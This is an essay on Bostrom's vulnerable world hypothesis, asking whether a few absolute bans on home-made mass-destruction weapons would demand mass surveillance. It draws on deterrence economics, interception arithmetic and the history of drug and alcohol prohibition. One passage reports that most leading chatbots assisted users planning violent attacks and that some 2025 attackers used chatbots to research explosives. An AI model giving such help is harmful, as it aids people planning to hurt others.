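# Does Enforcing a Few Absolute Bans Require Mass Surveillance and Force?

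## Why would a short list of bans need near-total monitoring?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that technological progress will eventually make the ruin of civilization very likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Others had toyed with the idea before, but Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named it and analyzed it carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

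A government that bans only a few things might still have to watch nearly everybody, and keep people ready to enter homes by force, if anyone could do the banned things at home and a single violation could kill millions. This is interesting for political theory because one would expect a government that forbids very little to need very little policing. Whether it would really need this much surveillance and force depends on several separate claims, and Bostrom's argument is the best place to find them.

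### An urn and a pane of glass

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and the others have been gray (somewhat harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than wise policy, and that luck matters because nobody can uninvent a technology.

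To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

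Bostrom considers what a government could do in that world and finds only bad options. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. The government could close every physics department, but some of the many unemployed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the secret on their own anyway. Confiscating metal would be hopeless, and confiscating glass and batteries would be little easier, because bits of glass lie scattered everywhere and people would hide their batteries. Meanwhile, bombs would begin destroying cities. In the version Bostrom labels optimistic, people abandon the cities, and states pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

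The law in this story has only one real prohibition, which almost everyone supports. The horrors come from trying to enforce it.

Glass and batteries do not in fact explode, but the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody could have ruled the scenario out beforehand. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the US armed forces, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he was sure that the real atomic bomb would never go off. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, and that much energy would cost only something like $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that at least two people have worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons, and that the obstacle is the supply of fissile material. This suggests that the difficulty of making nuclear weapons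 was a fact about nature that people could not have counted on before they discovered it, though it is not evidence that an easy route to mass destruction exists.

### What the hypothesis is

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make civilization's devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

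Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and gives it three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which is finding and stopping a forbidden act before someone carries it out. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, so it has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Most actors care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they had to sacrifice a great deal to do it.

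"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold well short of extinction because he is asking whether the default outcome would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and government, and an outcome can be that bad even if most people survive.

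Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen would rather ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable, since the answer changes with technology and institutions. That seems right, and it is useful here because the amount of policing a danger calls for is also a matter of degree. The two differ slightly on how close the danger is. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, an interview online by February 2026, Bostrom judged AI and biotechnology to be "still at least a little bit off" from a civilization-destroying stage. Nielsen holds that by 2026 bioengineering had already put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors, at much lower cost than nuclear weapons.

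### Which kind of vulnerability matters here

Bostrom sorts the ways a world can be vulnerable into types.

- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilization by accident, as if a physics experiment turned out to convert the Earth into strange matter.
- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it.
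- Type-2a: a technology gives powerful actors, mostly states, both the ability to cause devastation and an incentive to do so, as when whoever launches a nuclear strike first can expect to get away with it.
- Type-2b: a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.

Only a Type-1 world leads to watching individuals, because its danger comes from unknown people scattered through the population. In a Type-0 accident nobody intends any harm, so there is no plotter to catch. Polluters in a Type-2b case do their damage slowly and more or less in the open, so a state can fine them afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. In a Type-2a case the dangerous parties are governments, and Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance might even make matters worse by strengthening states already inclined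 to fight.

How easy a technology must be to make before it counts as a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much harm a single use does. Bostrom imagines a technology that takes five semi-skilled people a year of work to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. This would be a serious terrorist threat, but most cities would probably survive, and it might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, the technology would count, because one success anywhere is enough. A bomb that destroys only one city can also be a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so easy to make that hundreds of people would each set one off without needing to coordinate.

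### The argument by elimination

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out other remedies. He asks whether each remedy is a general solution, one that would work more or less whatever the black ball turned out to be.

Bostrom rejects giving up technology altogether, because it would require ending nearly all invention everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up selected technologies makes more sense to him. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, and speed up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. But this mostly delays the danger, and not for long if the destructive technology is much easier to develop than the protection against it.

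Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk. If one person is enough to cause devastation, shrinking the apocalyptic residual (the group of people willing to cause it) achieves nothing unless it shrinks to zero. Even for less extreme technologies, Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His reasoning is roughly that nobody knows how many willing people a given black ball would require, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude, treating one person as about as likely as ten, a hundred or a thousand. Halving the residual averts disaster only if the required number lies between the old size and the new one. That gap is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the chance that the number falls in the gap is between 0.3/6 and 0.3/3, or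 5 to 10 per cent.

Secrecy works only temporarily, because other people can rediscover whatever the first discoverer hides. Restricting materials works very well for some threats, as Bostrom says, but it cannot work if the ingredients are already everywhere when someone has the dangerous idea. Deterrence is useful against most people, but by definition it does not stop those who will accept any consequence to themselves, even if the police are certain to catch them. Risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads someone to take one of the other measures.

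This leaves preventive policing strong enough to stop even people who do not fear punishment. It also leaves global governance, because the pathogen could be made in a single country that declines to police its residents properly. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it is otherwise well run and declines only out of respect for its citizens' privacy.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks that Bostrom overlooks two options. People could map the space of possible technologies in advance so that they can avoid the black balls. They could also shrink the apocalyptic residual by fighting totalitarianism, which Ćirković suspects of producing many of its members. The Ye Wenjie of his title is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers through the Cultural Revolution and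 later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Neither option much weakens Bostrom's process of elimination, and Ćirković himself offers them as additions to Bostrom's framework. A map of black balls would also help people who want to use them. The claim about totalitarianism rests more on a novel than on data, and the arithmetic about halving also counts against it. Ćirković's more worrying point is that expanded surveillance and policing could radicalize more people, which would increase the number of attempts that monitoring has to stop.

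I think the main gap is that an alternative might work against a particular black ball even if no alternative handles every possible one. The word "general" makes this easy to miss.

A government with a short list of bans knows what is on it. For each item, it can check whether the ingredients are scarce or a defence exists, and it may find a less drastic solution than watching everyone. Bostrom's argument is strongest for a society that wants to guard against inventions nobody has thought of yet.

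### Few prohibitions, heavy enforcement

People discussing how much power a government has can easily confuse the breadth of its mandate with the intensity of its enforcement. Breadth is how many kinds of conduct the government may forbid. A narrow mandate is authority to enforce only a short, fixed list of prohibitions. Enforcement intensity is how hard the government has to work to make a prohibition effective.

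Enforcement intensity has four parts. Coverage is how many people, places and activities the authorities must watch. Reliability is the share of attempted violations they must stop before any harm occurs, known as the interception rate. Speed is how quickly they must act once the first signs appear. Force is what they must be ready to do to a person who will not stop.

A narrow ban can require far more monitoring than a broad law. A tax code covers almost every transaction in a country, yet tax offices audit only a small fraction of returns and tolerate some cheating. A ban on building nuclear bombs at the kitchen table wouldn't interfere with anyone's legitimate plans, but enforcing it could require inspecting every kitchen.

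A rough calculation shows how reliable enforcement might have to be. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, though this is a guess and he offers no count. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 of them. If each makes one attempt and the police stop 99 per cent, 80 attempts succeed. At 99.9 per cent, 8 succeed. If each success destroys a city, civilization would probably survive 8 of them. If each success releases a pathogen that kills billions, even one is too many, and the police would have to stop almost 99.99 per cent of attempts just to bring the expected number of successes down to one.

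The other parts depend on details of the technology. Bostrom lists three: how long it takes to put the technology to destructive use, how observable the steps are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from behaviour nobody wants to prohibit. Police would have time and visible signs to act on if a project took a year and a large building, but not if it took an afternoon and looked like cooking.

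Bostrom argues for a narrow mandate. The hypothesis supports the capacity to suppress, with extreme reliability, activities that a very large majority strongly condemns. It supports other increases in state power only insofar as they help create that capacity. It gives no reason to police drugs or opinions. But he does not require legitimacy. Under the hypothesis, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

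### How far Bostrom goes

The press has tended to report this as a plea for mass surveillance, and Bostrom has tended to correct it. After he discussed the idea at the TED conference in April 2019, he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*) that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but observes what a general capacity to survive a black ball would require. He also spoke of "huge downsides" and "massive risks". The paper describes a wearable monitoring device called a "freedom tag", and in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he explained that he chose the name to stress the device's Orwellian character. He said his gut sympathies are with the punks who stick it to the state, but on reflection he is closer to agnostic about whether pervasive monitoring would make the future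 better or worse.

He calls the reason for stronger policing pro tanto, meaning that it counts for something but other reasons may outweigh it. He says almost nothing about those other reasons because they lie outside the paper's scope. He adds that the weight of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also recommends starting with smaller measures: background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers, so that fewer people own the machines. These measures give partial protection, but he cautions that they cover only some scenarios, perhaps for a limited time.

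### Five premises

Stripped of the urn and the glass, the case for near-total monitoring under a narrow mandate comes to this:

1. Some people are beyond deterrence.
2. Society can tolerate very few successful violations, perhaps none.
3. The means of violation are cheap, ordinary and easy to hide.
4. No defence blunts the harm once an attack is under way.
5. The state must therefore stop attempts beforehand, and to do so it must watch everyone and keep force ready.

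The first four premises must all hold for the same technology at the same time. If everyone feared prison, the state could rely on the threat of punishment. If society could absorb a few successful attacks, ordinary police work might be enough. If the means were scarce, the state could guard them and leave people alone, and if a good defence existed, it could let an attack happen and fail. Real nuclear weapons seem to meet three of these premises. Some people would surely use one despite any threat, a single use would be a catastrophe, and Bostrom suspects that no adequate protection is possible. But they don't meet the third premise, because the means of making them are scarce, and no state has had to search people's homes for them.

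Even with all four in place, the fifth does not follow automatically. Stopping attempts beforehand requires watching everyone only if the authorities cannot tell in advance whom to watch. In a note, Bostrom mentions a partial version of his scheme, in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tag. That would be far less intrusive, but it would work only if the list left nobody out. He expects the motives in a world of easy nukes to include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. A list of known extremists would miss many of the people who were just curious.

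## Why is the threat of punishment not enough?

Most people who could rob a bank don't, partly because they expect to go to prison. Bostrom thinks the threat of punishment wouldn't stop everyone who could destroy a city, because a few people can't be deterred. If the threat worked on everyone, a government with a short list of bans could announce terrible penalties and leave people alone. How much danger the few exceptions pose depends on how many there are and whether they could actually carry out an attack.

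### How a threat deters

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay he first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it (more of whatever they value) than from spending their time and resources on something else. Let Y be what the offender gains, including any satisfaction that has nothing to do with money. Let f be the punishment, converted into an equivalent sum of money, and let p be the probability of conviction. The expected utility of the crime is then

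EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the expected net gain from a crime is Y − pf, where Y is the gain from the crime, p is the probability of punishment and f is its severity. The threat therefore deters such a person when Y is smaller than pf. For example, a thief who has a one-in-ten chance of a punishment as unpleasant as losing $20,000 faces an expected punishment of $2,000, so stealing $1,000 is a bad bet.

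In this model, a state can substitute harsher punishment for surveillance. If it catches half as many thieves and punishes each of them twice as harshly, thieves who are indifferent to risk are deterred just as much, and the police cost less. In the extreme case, the state could nearly abolish the police and rely on rare, dreadful punishments. Becker doubted that real offenders are indifferent to risk. Estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, which in his model means that they enjoy risk on balance. But as long as harsher sentences deter some crime, a state can enforce many laws without watching everybody.

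Becker also asked how many offences a society should put up with. His answer is usually more than zero, because beyond some point preventing another offence costs more than the harm it would do to its victims. By the same reasoning, the state would want almost no offences that could end civilization, and it would have to achieve that even though some people ignore its threats.

### Where the threat fails

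The simplest case is an attacker who does not mind dying. In Becker's model, a harsher punishment makes a crime less attractive only if the offender wants to keep what the punishment takes away. If someone plans to die in the attack, or doesn't care what happens afterwards, then U(Y − f) is the same as U(Y). Neither the punishment (f) nor the probability of being caught (p) then affects the decision, even if capture after the attack is certain.

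Punishment also has an upper limit, which the harm can exceed. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed people who cannot pay for all the damage they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. If the law makes injurers pay whether or not they were careless, Shavell's model predicts that an injurer with low enough assets will take no care at all.

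Criminal law partly fixes this. Shavell (1985) pointed out in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that the fine needed to deter someone may exceed everything that person owns, which is a reason to use prison instead. But prison has a limit too. An offender can serve at most one lifetime, so no court can make the sentence for killing a million people a million times worse than the sentence for killing one.

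The judgment-proof problem concerns accidents, so it fits a careless laboratory, whose owner risks only bankruptcy even if an accident could cause a pandemic, better than a terrorist. A deliberate attacker weighs the punishment against a private gain, which need not depend on the harm to the victims. An extortionist who threatens a city for $10 million can do enormous harm, but would probably rather give up the money than spend the rest of his life in prison. The limit on punishment matters much more when the attacker's gain grows with the harm, as it does for someone who wants as many people as possible to die. If such a person values success at G and their own life and liberty at L, punishment deters them only if its probability, p, is greater than G/L, which is impossible once G exceeds L.

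Finally, the authorities may not be able to find the attacker. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, lists this as one of the main reasons sanctions can be ineffective. A pathogen might spread for weeks before anyone realizes somebody released it on purpose. A successful enough attack could also destroy the police and the courts, so the chance of punishment might fall as the crime gets worse.

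### Punishment and denial

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt attackers afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which persuades them that the attack will fail. Denial can deter some people whom the threat of punishment does not. A suicide bomber who is willing to die may still be unwilling to die in a failed attack. If the police stop 99 attacks in 100, an attack worth G to the attacker if it succeeds has an expected value of only G/100, and the attacker may give up or choose another target.

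A low chance of success does not deter everyone either. Someone who loses nothing by trying might accept odds of one in a thousand, and someone who is delusional may not believe the odds. The police would then have to physically stop the attack.

Shavell's 2003 chapter offers a way to decide whether the law should prevent an act or punish it. A fence is the better way to stop people polluting a reservoir, because polluters are hard to catch and a fence is cheap. Putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving would be far too expensive, so the state punishes bad drivers instead. In Bostrom's worst case, punishment doesn't work well enough, as with the reservoir, but there is nothing to put a fence around, so prevention begins to resemble putting an officer in every car.

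As a middle course, the state can punish dangerous preparations before they lead to harm. In Shavell's example, an act benefits the person who does it by 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state imposes a penalty only when the harm occurs, the penalty must be at least 500 to deter, because 10 per cent of 500 is 50. If the state penalizes the act itself every time, a penalty of 50 is enough. By the same reasoning, a law against possessing a dangerous pathogen could deter people whom a law against mass murder would not. It would be especially useful against careless or curious people. But it is still only a threat, so it doesn't deter people with nothing to lose, and the state can punish preparations only if it discovers them.

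### How many misses could the world survive?

If one person in a million can't be deterred, the low end of Bostrom's guess, a world of 8.3 billion people has 8,300 such people. Suppose each of them tries once, the attempts are independent, and the police miss each attempt with probability q. The chance that nobody succeeds is then (1 − q) to the power of 8,300.

If a single success would destroy civilization, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it requires q to be at most about 0.0000127, or one miss in 79,000 attempts. This assumes each person makes only one attempt. If every new generation contained another 8,300 such people and the police did equally well each time, the chance of avoiding disaster for ten generations would be about 35 per cent.

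If civilization can survive 100 successes, the police need to intercept roughly 99 per cent of attempts. Missing one in 83 would produce 100 successes on average. To be 90 per cent sure of having no more than 100, the police could miss only about one in 94. That is still a demanding standard, but it allows hundreds of times as many mistakes as they could make if a single success were fatal.

The requirement also depends on how many of the 8,300 make a serious attempt, as the table below shows. The last column allows 100 successes on average.

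| Serious attempts | Tolerable misses if one success is fatal (90 per cent chance of none) | Tolerable misses if civilization can survive 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 83 |
| 830 | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 8 |
| 83 | 1 in 790 | All of them |
| 8 | 1 in 76 | All of them |

These numbers are probably too optimistic in one respect, because real attempts would not be independent. If one attacker found a way past the police, others could copy it. Bostrom also expects the first successful attack to give other people the idea. The police might therefore stop every attempt for years and then miss dozens in a month.

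### Why halving the residual does so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, whereas halving the number of burglars would presumably cut burglary by about half. The effects differ because burglaries add up one by one, while civilization is destroyed only if the damage passes a threshold.

Bostrom's uncertainty about the threshold comes from uncertainty about how deadly the technology would be. He considers it about equally likely that an ordinary person could use it to kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Reaching his threshold of 1.2 billion deaths would take about 1,200 successful attackers if each killed a million people, but only one if each could kill everyone. The number of attackers required, K, therefore ranges over about three orders of magnitude. The range might be wider if it is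 also uncertain how many people a technology would kill in practice.

Now suppose that K lies between 1 and 10^m, and that each factor of ten is equally likely. This is a log-uniform prior. If the residual has N members and all of them succeed, the probability that they are enough is

P(K ≤ N) = log₁₀ N / m

for any N within the range. Halving N takes about 0.30 off the top of this fraction, which gives Bostrom's 5 to 10 percentage points when m is between 3 and 6.

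The result is similar when measured as a share of the original risk. Halving the residual reduces the risk by a proportion of 0.30/log₁₀ N, which doesn't depend on m. With 8,300 people in the residual, that is a reduction of 7.7 per cent. Shrinking the residual to a tenth removes about 26 per cent of the risk, and shrinking it to a hundredth removes about half. If K can never be higher than about 1,200, halving the residual would not reduce the risk at all, because both 8,300 and 4,150 people are more than enough for any technology in the range.

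The same arithmetic applies to imperfect policing. Stopping half of all attacks reduces the number of successes as much as halving the number of attackers, so it too would remove only about 8 per cent of the risk. Stopping 90 per cent would remove about a quarter. Bostrom's calculation therefore favours policing over persuasion only if policing can get much closer to perfection. He thinks it can, given enough surveillance. The two are also worth combining, since the police can miss a larger share of attempts if fewer people make them.

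The prior reflects ignorance, and better information could change the answer. If people knew that a particular weapon would devastate civilization only after 5,000 successful attacks, cutting the residual from 8,300 to 4,150 would remove the danger. A government enforcing a short list of known bans might have some such information. Bostrom makes an exception for a new technology that at first requires special equipment and training. For the first few years, perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories could use it, and screening a few thousand applicants is much easier than changing everyone's motives.

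### How many people want this?

These calculations all start from a guess of one person in a million. Bostrom defends it by arguing that human character varies so much that some fraction of people will do almost anything, however immoral or self-defeating. He points to malicious hackers, who have shut down city services for ransom and also act out of ideology or curiosity. But he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a city's computers, so the comparison shows that such motives exist but gives little idea of how common they are.

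Researchers have paid more attention to dangerous technologies than to the people who might use them. Torres (2016) complained about this in *Agential Risks*, noting that a weapon causes a catastrophe only if someone uses it, whether through "error or terror". A few people have wanted to cause such a catastrophe. An article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, which publishes research on unconventional conflict, describes RISE, a Chicago group that in the 1970s hoped to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with environmentally conscious revolutionaries. It also discusses people who might take negative utilitarianism (the view that reducing suffering is what matters morally) to an extreme and conclude that ending all human life would be a mercy. Such motives are "by no means common" among terrorists, according to the article.

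Critics of Bostrom object that he groups very different people together. Many terrorists see mass killing as a means to something else, such as territory or the release of prisoners. A government can negotiate with them, and most of them would gain nothing from a ruined world. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer. They are also likely to have fewer friends and less money, and so to be less dangerous than a large terrorist organization.

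This seems right about the motives, but the table shows that the objection is very strong for a weapon like easy nukes and fairly weak for the worst pathogens. If only one person in 100 million wanted to destroy civilization, a hundredth of Bostrom's figure, there would be 83 such people. If each could destroy one city, civilization would probably survive even if the police stopped nobody, and there would be no good case for watching everyone. If each could release a pathogen that kills billions, the police could still miss no more than one in 790. Negotiation also has a problem, since paying one extortionist encourages others.

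Some recent evidence suggests that even strong grievances very rarely lead to violence. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, that AI is creating grievances by threatening people's jobs and communities. In April 2026, a 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, after writing that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Yet Veilleux-Lepage estimates that hundreds of millions of people have similar anxieties and frustrations and that fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over them, a rate well below one in a million. The comparison is imperfect because these grievances are new and the alleged attackers had specific targets. More people might also act if acting were as easy as connecting a battery. Still, the comparison suggests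 that Bostrom's figure could easily be too high.

### Could they do it?

People who want to destroy civilization have rarely had the ability to do it. Several violent groups have shown an interest in destroying humanity, but according to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), their ambition has historically "vastly outweighed their capability".

The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bostrom notes that it also tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. It had money, laboratories, trained scientists and several years to work, but as far as anyone knows, its biological weapons killed nobody. Much of the trouble was organizational. The leaders valued loyalty over skill, secrecy cut the scientists off from outsiders who could have corrected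 them, and the group attacked before it was ready.

Aum's failure is good evidence that present technology does not create a Type-1 vulnerability, but much weaker evidence about what a future technology would do. Aum failed at difficult things, and Bostrom's argument is about a technology that would be easy to use. The qualities that attract people to apocalyptic groups may also make them bad at long technical projects, but a badly run cult could still connect a battery to a piece of metal.

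The same problem affects the general observation that terrible things already seem possible yet hardly ever happen. They may be harder to do than they look, the people who want to do them may be less capable than feared, or ordinary police work may be more effective than people think. The last explanation would be a reason to continue with ordinary police work. The first two are reassuring only until somebody makes the task easier or helps the people who want to do it.

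Competent people sometimes have terrible intentions. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists in the United States, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. One skilled insider may be more dangerous than a cult of amateurs. Bostrom mentions that American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens now have to assess whether employees with access to them are suitable.

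### Does AI supply the missing competence?

If lack of skill is the main thing that stops would-be destroyers, a machine that gives anyone expert advice could remove that protection. Veilleux-Lepage lists several 2025 attacks and plots in which suspects reportedly used AI. In May a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. The FBI described him as nihilistic, and federal investigators said the suspects in the case had used an AI chat program to research explosives. In June police on Long Island arrested a person who had allegedly used AI to make seven explosive devices. There were similar allegations about a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January.

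It is unclear whether AI enabled any of these people to do something they could not have done without it. They may just have used a chatbot where earlier attackers would have used a search engine. A 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited in CTC Sentinel, found that eight in ten leading chatbots typically assisted users who were planning violent attacks. This is alarming, but it doesn't show that the assistance was useful. RAND, an American research organization, measured usefulness more directly in a 2024 study. Teams that planned a biological attack with the help of a language model did not produce significantly better plans than teams that had only the internet. However, the models RAND tested are now badly out of date, so the result is weak evidence about those available at the end of 2026.

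The article also discusses a "capability floor", the minimum skill needed to carry out an effective attack. On this view, the main near-term danger is that AI will lower the floor, so that unskilled and only mildly committed people can do what once took an organization. Making the most capable attackers more capable would matter less. The cases from 2025 fit this view reasonably well, since they involved individuals or very small groups using ordinary weapons. They are evidence of a possible increase in small attacks, but none came close to devastating civilization.

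Still, a lower skill floor would matter a lot if a civilization-destroying technology did appear. Suppose that only one in a thousand of Bostrom's 8,300 people, or about eight, is now competent enough to make a serious attempt. If AI raised that share to one in ten, there would be 830, even though nobody had become more malicious. Where a single success is fatal, the police could then miss only one attempt in 7,900, compared with one in 76 before. AI might also help an attacker avoid the kind of failure that hampered Aum, because someone who can get technical advice from a machine doesn't need to recruit a team of scientists or keep them loyal. The police would also lose possible informants, since an attacker who works alone has no accomplices.

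## What does the record of banning cheap, easily hidden goods show?

Nobody has had to enforce a ban on a city-destroying weapon that people can make at home. The nearest evidence comes from bans on other cheap, easily hidden goods, such as alcohol, drugs and home-made guns. Enforcement has often made these goods scarcer or more expensive, but it has almost never come close to eliminating them. Whether this record means that a ban on easy nukes would be hopeless, or would need a police state, depends on why the earlier bans fell short.

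### What makes a ban hard to enforce

Confiscating goods that cost little to make does little damage to the people who trade in them. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) reports that a gram of cocaine that sells for over $100 in Chicago costs barely $1 when it leaves Colombia. If police destroy a shipment in Colombia, traffickers can therefore replace it for about 1 per cent of its final price. Small goods are also easy to hide and carry. Producers who use ordinary ingredients are hard to spot, because buying sugar and yeast is not suspicious. And if anyone could be a producer, the state has no short list of factories to inspect.

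Violators can hide more easily when lawful uses of a banned good look the same as unlawful ones. When the United States banned alcoholic drinks in 1920, it still allowed alcohol for medicine, industry and religious services. The Federal Judicial Center's *Prohibition in the Federal Courts* describes how George Remus, a Chicago lawyer, used the medical exception. He set up a pharmaceutical business, bought several distilleries whose whiskey he could legally sell as medicine, and had hijackers steal his own shipments so he could sell the whiskey to bootleggers. He made tens of millions of dollars.

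Finally, many banned trades have no victim who complains. A heroin buyer doesn't report the sale the way a burglary victim reports a break-in, so the police have to go looking for the crime, usually through informants, undercover purchases, searches and wiretaps.

### How an illegal market responds

*Risks and Prices* (Reuter and Kleiman, 1986) gives the standard account of drug enforcement. Drug dealers are in business to make money, so they pass the costs that police impose on them to their customers, and enforcement acts almost like a tax. If the police seized a third of all drugs every year, traffickers would ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and the price would rise to cover the loss.

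Most of the "tax" compensates sellers for danger. Caulkins and Reuter attributed 24 per cent of cocaine's 1990 retail price to the risk of prison and 33 per cent to the risk of violence. Seizures of drugs and assets accounted for only 8 to 11 per cent, and the wholesale price in Colombia for 1 per cent. Smugglers charged around $13,500 to bring in a kilogram of cocaine, while a courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. Prohibition therefore works in the sense that it makes drugs far more expensive than they would otherwise be.

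Enforcement is much less effective at removing sellers. Imprisoning a dealer leaves the customers in place, and someone else can earn a living supplying them. In an established market, the replacements include dealers just out of prison, whose criminal records make it hard to find other work. If a government destroys coca or opium crops, farmers in another lawless region tend to replace the lost supply.

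How far a higher price reduces drug use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent (given here without its minus sign). Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, report that estimates for illegal drugs centre on about one-half, though the data are poor and the estimates vary a lot. When the elasticity is below one, users cut back by a smaller percentage than the price rises, so they spend more.

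Suppose people in a town buy 1,000 doses of a drug a day at $10 each, and the elasticity is one-half at every price. The table shows what it would take to reduce their consumption.

| Reduction in use | Price of a dose | Doses sold per day | Users' daily spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 50 per cent | $40 | 500 | $20,000 |
| 90 per cent | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| 99 per cent | $100,000 | 10 | $1,000,000 |

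Real users would run out of money well before the last row, so the elasticity can't stay at one-half throughout. But the first few steps are realistic enough to show the problem. If the elasticity were 1.5 instead, the police could halve consumption by raising the price to about $16, and spending would fall to about $7,900.

The spending roughly equals the resources that suppliers use up, because when sellers compete, the money they take in goes on making, smuggling and hiding the drug, and on paying people to risk prison or injury. In the example, a ban that halves drug use also doubles the resources going into the drug trade, not counting the cost of police and prisons. Harsher punishment also raises the profits of the dealers who don't get caught.

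Becker and colleagues conclude that, if the elasticity of demand for drugs is one-half, a war on drugs is worth its cost only when drug use harms society more than twice as much as it benefits users. They think a tax on legal drugs could reduce consumption by more than even an efficient ban. Neither point supports tolerating home-made weapons of mass destruction, because a weapon that could kill millions would do far more than twice as much harm as good, and no sensible government would license and tax it. The model still helps explain why the last few violations are so expensive to prevent.

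### Alcohol under Prohibition

Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimate that Americans' drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its previous level at the start of Prohibition in 1920, then climbed back to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. It was virtually the same just after repeal in 1933 as in the last years of the ban. Because illegal sales went unrecorded, they inferred consumption from statistics on mortality, mental health and crime, which tend to rise and fall with heavy drinking.

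This suggests that Prohibition worked fairly well for a short time, until suppliers learned to evade it. Miron (1999) was more sceptical, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. He suggests that demand may have been inelastic, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or evading the law may have cost so little that prices didn't rise much. All these estimates depend on indirect evidence, and drinking also changes for reasons unrelated to the ban. Wartime restrictions came just before Prohibition, and the Depression had made people poorer by the time it ended. But even on the most favourable estimate, almost a third of the drinking continued.

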